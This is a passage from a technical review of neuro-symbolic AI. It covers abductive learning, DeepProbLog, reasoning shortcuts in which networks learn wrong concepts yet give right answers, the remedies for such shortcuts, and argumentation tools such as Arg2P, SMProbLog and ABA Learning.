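4. The system picks the pair that best fits the network's predictions. The first has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the second 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so it picks (0,1).
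5. The network trains on the labels 0 and 1 as if a person had supplied them.

DeepProbLog needs a program of two lines:

```
nn(reader, [Image], D, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Image,D).
total(A,B,T) :- digit(A,M), digit(B,N), T is M+N.
```

The first line declares `digit` as a neural predicate, meaning its probabilities come from a neural network, here called `reader`. The rest is ordinary ProbLog. The probability that the two images add up to 1 is 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22, and training adjusts the network to raise it. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) explains that the program calculates how much each digit's probability affects the result and passes this back to the network. In this example, the network learns as if the labels were (0,1) with a weight of 0.73 and (1,0) with a weight of 0.27.

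Abductive learning therefore uses only its best guess, while DeepProbLog also considers the alternatives. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) points out that a wrong guess becomes training data, and later rounds can reinforce the error. However, abductive learning works with any solver, whereas DeepProbLog has to account for every proof, which can be slow.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) compares the method with a conventional network that learns sums directly from pairs of images. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97% of sums right and the conventional network 93%. With 300 pairs, the figures were 67% and 24%, although DeepProbLog's accuracy varied widely between runs. DeepProbLog needs less data because it only has to learn ten digits, not a hundred combinations. The network trained on single digits also added two-digit numbers with 93% accuracy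 without further training. Adding digits is trivial for current AI models, but the results remain interesting because the method needed so little labelling.

*Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018), the original abductive learning paper, had a harder task. Its method was inspired by Charles Bowditch, who deciphered Mayan numerals by guessing at readings and rejecting those that made the dates inconsistent. The system was trained on images of binary equations, labelled only as correct or incorrect. It was given the rules for how equations are built and how to carry a digit, but had to abduce which symbol each image stood for and what two digits add up to. After training on equations of 5 to 8 symbols, it judged equations of up to 26 symbols with more than 80% accuracy. Two neural networks trained on the full range of lengths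 fell towards chance accuracy on the longer equations.

### Learning rules with the help of abduction

Abduction can also help a system learn rules without images. Kakas's encyclopedia entry *Abduction* gives an example with one rule, that people are sad if they are tired and poor. Ale and Kr are lecturers, Oli is a student, and all three are tired. Ale and Kr are sad and Oli is not, but nobody has recorded who is poor. Abduction therefore assumes that Ale and Kr are poor and Oli is not. Induction then treats these assumptions as examples and learns `poor(X) :- lecturer(X)`.

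An ILP system without abduction could have learned that lecturers are sad, but this new rule would bypass the existing one and explain less. The combined method's drawback is that it generalises from unchecked assumptions.

Progol 5 combines abduction and induction in this way, and the Robot Scientist project used it to propose functions for genes. However, Progol 5's abduction is very restricted. In 2003, *Hybrid abductive inductive learning* introduced HAIL, a system that uses full abductive logic programming instead and so can learn several rules from a single example. If the records in Kakas's example also left out who is tired, explaining why Ale is sad would require two assumptions, and HAIL could turn each into a rule.

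A related method, abductive concept learning, learns integrity constraints as well. In another of Kakas's examples, the system has to learn what a father is from records that omit David's sex. It learns that a father is a male parent and assumes that David is male. But the same kind of assumption would make Kathy a father, so it also learns the constraint that nobody is both male and female. Since the records list Kathy as female, this constraint prevents the system from assuming she is male.

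Meta_Abd applies this combination to raw images. In *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data*, Dai and Muggleton (2020) train it on rows of handwritten digits, each labelled only with a single number as the answer. It has to learn both to recognise the digits and to compute the answer from them, and each task depends on the other. If the images show 1, 2 and 3 and the answer is 6, the program could be adding or multiplying. Meta_Abd proposes a program, abduces the digit labels that would make it produce the answer, and multiplies the network's probability for those labels by a score that favours short programs. The network then trains on the labels that give the highest product.

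Dai and Muggleton trained their system on rows of two to five digits and tested it on sums of up to 100 digits. They report that it was more accurate than the systems they compared it with and needed less data. On sums of ten digits, where the correct answer averages about 45, neural networks designed for arithmetic were off by at least 21 on average. DeepProbLog was given the complete program and only had to learn to recognize the digits, but its training on sums had not finished after 72 hours.

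More recent work mostly changes how the network gets its corrected labels. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) lists several successors. One from 2024 weighs all candidate labels instead of picking one, which brings it close to DeepProbLog. In 2025, Abductive Reflection trained the network to locate its inconsistent predictions before the solver repairs them, and other systems introduced the training in stages.

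### Right answers from wrong concepts

All these systems learn from final answers, and a network can reach the right answers with the wrong concepts. Suppose a lender's network reads scanned bank records and looks for signs of arrears and bankruptcy. The program has two rules:

```
refuse(X) :- arrears(X).
refuse(X) :- bankrupt(X).
```

The training data contain the lender's past decisions but not the reasons for them. Now suppose the network learns the two concepts the wrong way round:

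| True situation | Network's labels | Program's decision | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Accept | Accept |
| Arrears only | Bankruptcy only | Refuse | Refuse |
| Bankruptcy only | Arrears only | Refuse | Refuse |
| Both | Both | Refuse | Refuse |

Because every decision is right, more data of the same kind will never correct the network. But a customer in arrears would be told that the reason for the refusal was bankruptcy, which is false even though the derivation accurately reflects the computation.

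Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut, which means that a system predicts correctly and obeys its rules while misidentifying the concepts. They also show how to count a task's possible shortcuts. Let g be a true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports instead, and β the decision that follows from the rules. The number of shortcuts is the number of relabellings α for which

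β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data,

minus one for the correct labelling. In the lender's case, "neither" has to stay as it is, but each of the three situations that lead to refusal could be relabelled as any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 relabellings, of which 26 are shortcuts. Under one of them, the network reports bankruptcy for everyone the lender refuses.

Digit addition is unusually safe from shortcuts. There are none when the training data include the full range of sums and one network reads each digit separately. If the data consist only of 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every wrong reading of these digits. Good results on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform on tasks like the lender's.

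Shortcuts do no harm as long as only the decisions matter and the rules stay the same. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a car has to stop for pedestrians and red lights, and its network confuses the two, but the car still stops whenever it should. If the car is converted into an ambulance, with a rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, it will drive at pedestrians. A shield or a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would have the same fault if it relied on this network.

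Combining logic and networks in a different way does not solve the problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) proves that shortcuts affect DeepProbLog and argues that they affect any system whose training does not measure the quality of its concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, final answers alone cannot identify the right concepts.

### How often shortcuts occur

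The DeepProbLog paper of 2019 includes a direct measurement. Each image shows two different coins, and the training label states only whether they have the same side up. Two networks have to learn to read one coin each. Four solutions fit the labels equally well, because either network can take either coin and "heads" and "tails" can be swapped. In some versions, a few images also came with the correct side for one of the coins. The table shows the outcomes of 100 runs for each version:

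| Images with a coin label | Solved with the intended concepts | Solved with other concepts | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 33 | 56 |
| 5 | 40 | 21 | 39 |
| 10 | 92 | 1 | 7 |
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 4 |

Without coin labels, three quarters of the successful runs ended in shortcuts, as one would expect if training picked one of the four solutions at random. In another task, the system had to learn to read three digits, given only that the third was the sum of the first two. Without a safeguard, the network quickly learned to read every digit as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0.

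These are artificial tasks, designed so that several solutions would fit. Marconato and colleagues cite many other benchmarks with shortcuts but say it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications. Measuring this would require correct labels for the concepts, and a company that had those labels could have trained its model on them.

### Which interpretation training settles on

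If several interpretations fit the data, something else has to determine which one the network learns. Gao and Jiang studied this for a version of abductive learning that weighs all compatible labels by their probability, as DeepProbLog does in the digit example. Their central quantity is the legal evidence, the probability that the network's labels satisfy all the constraints together.

They prove that if any two compatible interpretations differ in at least two labels, training cannot change the current interpretation once the legal evidence is above one half, whether that interpretation is right or wrong. For example, if exactly one of two photographs shows a cat, and the network gives the first a 0.8 probability of being the cat and the second 0.3, the legal evidence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. To reclassify the first photograph, the network would have to lower its probability through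 0.5, where the legal evidence is exactly 0.5 whatever the probability for the second photograph. But each training step raises the legal evidence, provided the steps are small enough, so the probability never reaches 0.5, and the network stays wrong if the cat is in the second photograph.

The theorem does not cover the lender's network, because "arrears only" and "both" differ in just one label. It also assumes that the network's lower layers are fixed and that each step uses all the data.

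Before the lock-in, the outcome can depend on details of training that have nothing to do with the concepts. A correction to one image also changes the network's predictions for other images, and Gao and Jiang varied only the pattern of this spillover. They trained the network on 24 photographs of cats and birds in six groups of four, giving it only the number of cats in each group. These counts fit 9,216 labellings. All 96 runs matched every count, but 93 of them mislabelled at least one photograph. From the same starting point, the four spillover patterns always led to four different labellings. Once the legal evidence passed one half, all 288 attempts to change the labels by altering the training failed.

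Removing the ambiguity did not always help. In another experiment, the counts for pairs of photographs allowed only the correct labelling. But a pair with one cat and one bird, taken alone, fits the reversed labels equally well, so such pairs reinforce a network that already tends to reverse them. When these pairs made up 90% of the training objective, all 96 runs found the right labels. At 98%, 25 runs ended with all 256 labels reversed, even though this violated many of the counts. Checking that only one interpretation fits the rules therefore does not guarantee that training will find it.

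The spillover patterns and the 98% weighting were chosen to test the theory, so these failure rates are not estimates of what happens in practice. The most relevant experiment trained whole networks in the ordinary way on 1,024 photographs, using two standard algorithms, SGD and Adam. In all 28 cases where both algorithms matched every count from the same starting network, they settled on different labels, with a median of 90 disagreements. Each extra percentage point of mislabelled training photographs was associated with a drop of about one percentage point in accuracy on new photographs. A lender that changed only its training algorithm could therefore start giving customers different reasons for the same refusals.

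### What the remedies cost

The most reliable remedy for shortcuts is to label some of the concepts. In the coin experiment, ten labelled images raised the share of runs with the intended concepts from 11% to 92%. Harder tasks need many more labels, because in the worst case every combination of concepts needs one, and each added yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the work by comparing each input with a few labelled prototypes of each concept. According to Marconato and colleagues, this can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if the concepts look clearly different. But neither prototypes nor full labelling has eliminated shortcuts on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes. Another AI model could supply the labels cheaply, but it would add its own errors.

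A second remedy is to add rules or tasks that treat the confused concepts differently. Suppose the lender's data also show which cases went to its insolvency team, and a new rule sends every bankrupt customer there. This reduces the 26 shortcuts to three, all of which concern whether bankrupt customers are also in arrears. None of the three would give the wrong reason to a customer who is only in arrears. Adding such a rule takes little work if the records exist, but some rules, such as the one for adding digits, cannot be amended.

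The effect of an extra task is also easy to misjudge. For the two sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, Marconato and colleagues suggest training on the products as well and conclude that only the correct reading then remains, but a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets 9 and 20. Training on which digit is larger would exclude the swap. Software can check for such shortcuts before training. The tool countrss estimates the number of shortcuts in a task, and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) uses answer set programming to search for them exhaustively and add constraints until none is left.

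Some remedies need neither labels nor new rules. On the three-digit task, where the network had collapsed to zeros, training worked once it included a large enough penalty for giving most images the same label. With a smaller penalty, the network sometimes still learned a wrong solution. The penalty only discourages a network from merging concepts, so it may not affect one that swaps arrears and bankruptcy, which still uses both labels.

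If shortcuts remain, the system can at least show which concepts are doubtful. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears, which trains several networks to reach the right answers through different concepts and averages their labels. For a customer in arrears, half of the lender's networks might predict arrears and the other half bankruptcy. The average is then 50% for each, although every network's prediction leads to refusal. A single network that predicts the two concepts independently cannot represent this. If it gave each a probability of 50%, there would be a 25% chance of neither, and so a 25% chance that the program accepts a customer whom the lender refused. Training penalises this, which pushes the network towards certainty about one interpretation, whether or not it is correct.

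Training several networks takes more computation and does not correct the concepts. But it allows an honest explanation, which is that the customer was refused for arrears or bankruptcy and the system cannot determine which. The networks' disagreements also show a loan officer which records are worth labelling.

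## Argumentation as a way to combine the methods

When two networks disagree about a customer, the lender has two explanations for the same refusal and no way to weigh them. Formal argumentation, which is central to the proposal by Calegari and colleagues, is designed for such conflicts.

An argument is a chain of rules that leads from premises to a conclusion. It attacks another argument if its conclusion contradicts something the other argument concludes or relies on. If two arguments contradict each other, a priority between their rules can decide which one wins. A simple procedure then labels the arguments:

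1. It accepts every argument that has no attackers, or whose attackers it has already rejected.
2. It rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, and labels the remaining arguments undecided.

### Two cars and a rain sensor

Calegari and colleagues demonstrate this with a program for self-driving cars. In a simpler notation, its main lines are:

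```
sensor(rain).
believes(car1, rain).
believes(car2, -rain).
general_limit(100).

s: sensor(W) => W.
b: believes(Car, W) => W.

rain => limit(60).
-rain, general_limit(N) => limit(N).
-rain => may_overtake.
```

The arrow leads from premises to a conclusion that other arguments can defeat. A minus sign marks a statement as false, and W stands for either `rain` or `-rain`. The sensor reports rain, car 1 believes it is raining, and car 2 believes it is not. The general speed limit is 100 km/h, but a local rule lowers it to 60 km/h in the rain. A separate priority can rank the sensor rule (s) above the belief rule (b).

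The tool Arg-tuProlog, or Arg2P for short, gave these labels in three runs:

| Run | It is raining | Limit of 60 | Limit of 100 | Permission to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reports rain, no priorities | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Sensor reports rain and has priority | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Sensor reports no rain and has priority | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |

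In the first run, the sensor and car 1 each provide an argument for rain, and car 2 provides one against it. The two sides attack each other, so the procedure cannot accept either. The labels do not depend on the number of arguments on each side, so the two-to-one majority for rain makes no difference. With the priority, the sensor's argument defeats car 2's. Car 1's argument then has no surviving attacker, so the procedure accepts it as well.

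Suppose the passenger in car 2 asks why the car is driving at only 60 km/h. Tracing the labels back shows that the only argument for 100 km/h requires dry weather, that only the car's own belief supported dry weather, and that the sensor's report overrides that belief. A justification tree for the limit of 60 km/h would show the sensor's report but not the argument it defeated. The labels also show that ranking the sources would settle the first run.

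They do not determine what the car should do in the meantime. The general limit stays accepted in the first run because it does not depend on the weather, and Calegari and colleagues conclude that the cars can rely only on that limit. The cars could therefore drive at 100 km/h on a road that may be wet, although 60 would be the cautious choice. The priority is also crude, because a sensor that wrongly reported dry weather would override contrary information from any number of cars.

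The third run amounts to a "what if" question, but a person changed the sensor's report by hand. With abduction, the system could look for such changes itself, for example by searching for assumptions under which overtaking would be permissible. Probabilities could replace the fixed ranking of sources, and Calegari and colleagues suggest weighting each car's belief by the car's credibility, perhaps based on its record of sanctions. They describe these uses of abduction and probabilities but do not implement them. They give induction no role in this example, but it could learn local rules like the limit of 60 from past decisions.

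### A 17-year-old under two laws

*Explainability through argumentation in logic programming* (Billi, Calegari and colleagues, 2021) applies Arg2P to real legislation. Its case study is CrossJustice, which advises lawyers and citizens on defendants' rights in several EU countries. Lawyers helped translate EU directives and the corresponding national laws into Prolog.

In one example, Nino is 17 and faces a criminal hearing in Poland. An EU directive defines a child as anyone under 18 and gives children the right to have a parent or guardian with them in court. Polish law gives a similar right to minors, but treats a 17-year-old as an adult. Arg2P therefore builds one argument that Nino is a child and another that Nino is an adult. The EU rules are strict (they allow no exceptions), while the Polish rules are defeasible, so the argument that Nino is a child prevails and Nino has the right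 under the directive.

A lawyer can see from the attack between the two arguments that the laws define "child" differently, instead of having to compare the rules one by one. But the tool found this conflict only because a programmer had declared that nobody can be both a child and an adult. Billi and colleagues acknowledge that programmers must enter every conflict in advance.

The graph also does not reveal mistakes in the rules. Polish law covers minors from the age of 13, but the published program requires an age above 13. The program's Polish rules would therefore give a 13-year-old no right, and no attack in the graph would reveal the error.

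### ProbLog as argumentation

CrossJustice uses none of the three methods that the proposal wanted to combine with argumentation. Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) is more closely linked to them. In ABA, every argument rests on rules and assumptions. Each assumption has a contrary, and an argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of one of its assumptions. Negation as failure fits this pattern. In the credit program, the argument for accepting Ana assumes `not risky(ana)`, so any argument for `risky(ana)` attacks it.

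Toni, Potyka and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding ProbLog as Probabilistic Argumentation*, also treat probabilistic facts as assumptions, and compare them to abducibles. No rule can derive the contrary of such a fact, so nothing can attack it, but it is available only in some worlds. With the line `0.2 :: arrears(ana)`, there are two cases:

- In the world where Ana is in arrears (probability 0.2), there is an argument that she is risky. It defeats the argument for accepting her.
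- In the other world (probability 0.8), nothing attacks the argument for accepting her.

The probability of `accept(ana)` is therefore 0.8, as before. Toni and colleagues prove that ProbLog's probability for a query always equals the total probability of the worlds with an accepted argument for it. Adding the probabilities of the separate arguments can give too high a figure, as it did for the two proofs of the Stromboli eruption.

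Toni and colleagues hope this will lead to new kinds of explanation for ProbLog's answers, but leave them to future work. An argument graph already has one clear advantage over a proof that Ana is risky, because it also includes the case for accepting her.

### When arguments attack each other

People often hold arguments that attack each other, and encoding these can create loops through negation, which ordinary ProbLog rejects. *SMProbLog* (Totis, De Raedt and Kimmig, 2023) extends ProbLog to handle such loops. In one example, Diane has to choose between two hotels. She finds Hotel X too expensive with probability 0.6, which is a reason to stay at Y, and Hotel Y too noisy with probability 0.7, which is a reason to stay at X. Staying at either hotel rules out the other.

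| Diane's objections | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | Neither hotel |
| X is too expensive | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | Hotel Y |
| Y is too noisy | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Hotel X |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Either hotel |

When both objections hold, the rules allow two solutions, as in the doorbell program. SMProbLog divides the probability equally between them, so Diane stays at X with probability 0.28 + 0.21 = 0.49 and at Y with probability 0.18 + 0.21 = 0.39.

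Some worlds have no solution. Suppose that someone who trusts virologists considers a vaccine safe unless it is dangerous, someone who trusts newspapers considers it a reasonable risk unless it is safe, and someone who trusts Facebook considers it dangerous unless it is a reasonable risk. A person who trusts all three cannot reach a consistent set of conclusions. If the probabilities of trusting them are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, SMProbLog reports an inconsistency with probability 0.189. This is more useful than spreading that probability over the other worlds, because the programmer can see how likely the rules are to be inconsistent.

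SMProbLog can also learn probabilities, but not the rules. Totis and colleagues took 283 argument graphs from a collection of short texts, gave each argument and relation a random probability, and generated examples of accepted and rejected arguments. With at least 100 examples per graph, the system recovered the original probabilities with an average error below 10 percentage points. The examples came from the same kind of model, so the test shows that the learning method works, but not that people's beliefs follow such a model.

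### Learning a rule and then its exceptions

ABA Learning comes closest to combining induction, assumptions and argumentation in one system. *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2024) describes it as a debate in which the system conjectures general rules and then looks for exceptions to them.

In their main example, the system already has the rule that Quakers are pacifists unless they are abnormal. Two people, a and b, are both Quakers and Republicans, but a is a pacifist and b is not. The system learns in four steps:

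1. It finds the fewest facts that would fit the examples. One is that b is an abnormal Quaker.
2. It generalises this fact to the rule that Republicans are abnormal Quakers. But a is also a Republican, so a would no longer count as a pacifist.
3. It adds an assumption to the new rule, which now applies only to normal Republicans, and records a as an exception.
4. It generalises the exception to the rule that a normal Quaker is not a normal Republican.

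The system introduced the concept of a normal Republican, which it had not been given, to repair a rule. In a comparison with ILASP, it solved all ten learning problems, each in under 25 seconds. ILASP solved five, ran out of time on two, and could not express a solution to the other three in its vocabulary. When De Angelis and colleagues added the missing concepts by hand for one of these three, ILASP solved it in about 37 seconds. The comparison reports running times but not accuracy on new cases.

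The example also shows that rules can fit the data without being able to predict new cases. The recorded facts do not distinguish a from b, so the learned rules allow either to be a pacifist. This counts as success because at least one solution matches every example, but the rules cannot predict whether another Republican Quaker is a pacifist. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2025) later explore learning agents that could respond to such conflicts by consulting people or databases.

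*Object-Centric Neuro-Argumentative Learning* (Jacob, Kori et al., 2025) connects ABA Learning to a neural network that divides an image into objects and identifies their shape, colour and size. Training the network on labelled objects guards against reasoning shortcuts but requires the labels that the systems in the previous section are designed to avoid. From ten positive and ten negative images per task, the system learned rules that were almost perfect on most of six tasks with simple shapes. It did worse on two tasks that involved the relative position of objects. On one class of more realistic images, its F1 score was 0.68, compared with over 0.80 for an earlier neuro-symbolic system.

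The rules were not always easy to read. For images that contain a blue square, the system learned to look for a square that is neither red nor green. The two descriptions are equivalent only because the images have three colours. Jacob and colleagues found that such indirect definitions also made complex rules harder to learn.

Other recent systems use the same ideas. Another paper by De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2025) applies ABA Learning to legal cases, using a neural network to extract the facts from the text. In *Deep Arguing*, Gould and Toni (2026) use a neural network to build arguments directly from past cases. Each case supports its own label and attacks other labels, so the explanation consists of similar cases rather than rules. They report accuracy competitive with standard methods on tables and images. None of these systems combines argumentation with all three methods.

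### What the combination costs

One obstacle is that the methods do not agree on what a program with several solutions means. The hotel program gives different results under four existing approaches:

| Approach when both objections hold | Hotel X | Hotel Y | X is too expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the probability equally (SMProbLog) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Give each solution the full probability, then rescale everything (P-Log) | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
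| Report a range (credal semantics) | 0.28 to 0.70 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Leave the choice undecided (the labelling procedure) | 0.28, with 0.42 undecided | 0.18, with 0.42 undecided | 0.60 |

P-Log even changes the probability that X is too expensive, which the programmer had set to 0.6. Totis and colleagues reasonably consider this counterintuitive.

Passing rules from one system to another can therefore change their meaning. The learned rules about a and b match the examples if one suitable solution is enough. A system such as Jacob and colleagues', which accepts only what holds in every solution, would not conclude that a is a pacifist. SMProbLog would give a and b each a 50% chance of being a pacifist.

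Combining the methods also multiplies the computation. A program with ten abducibles and ten probabilistic facts has 1,024 possible sets of assumptions and 1,024 worlds, which makes over a million combinations to label if the system cannot share work between them. Turning rules into explicit arguments can also produce an exponentially large graph, according to *Splitting Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2026), which proposes solving the problem in parts. SMProbLog has to list the solutions for each world, and this step dominated its running time even in tests with only two to four people. Learning adds another search, which De Angelis, Proietti and Toni call "highly nondeterministic" in *Greedy ABA Learning for Case-Based Reasoning*, because the system can generalise the same fact in many ways.

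The hardest question for ethical uses is when a probability may override a prohibition. Some researchers accept any argument with a probability above 0.5, but Totis and colleagues call this threshold arbitrary. In one of their examples, an argument holds with probability 0.6, and its attack on a second argument succeeds with probability 0.6. If the second argument would otherwise be certain, its probability is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. If the first argument were for a ban on overtaking and the second for permission to overtake, both would pass the 0.5 threshold.

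Priorities avoid this contradiction because the ban takes precedence. But they don't reflect how likely the ban is to apply, so a sensor barely better than chance counts as much as a perfect one. Calegari and colleagues want both priorities and weights but don't specify which should prevail when they conflict. A sensible division would use probabilities for facts, such as whether it is raining, and priorities for conflicts between norms. Someone would still have to decide how likely rain must be before the ban on overtaking takes effect, and that threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake could do.
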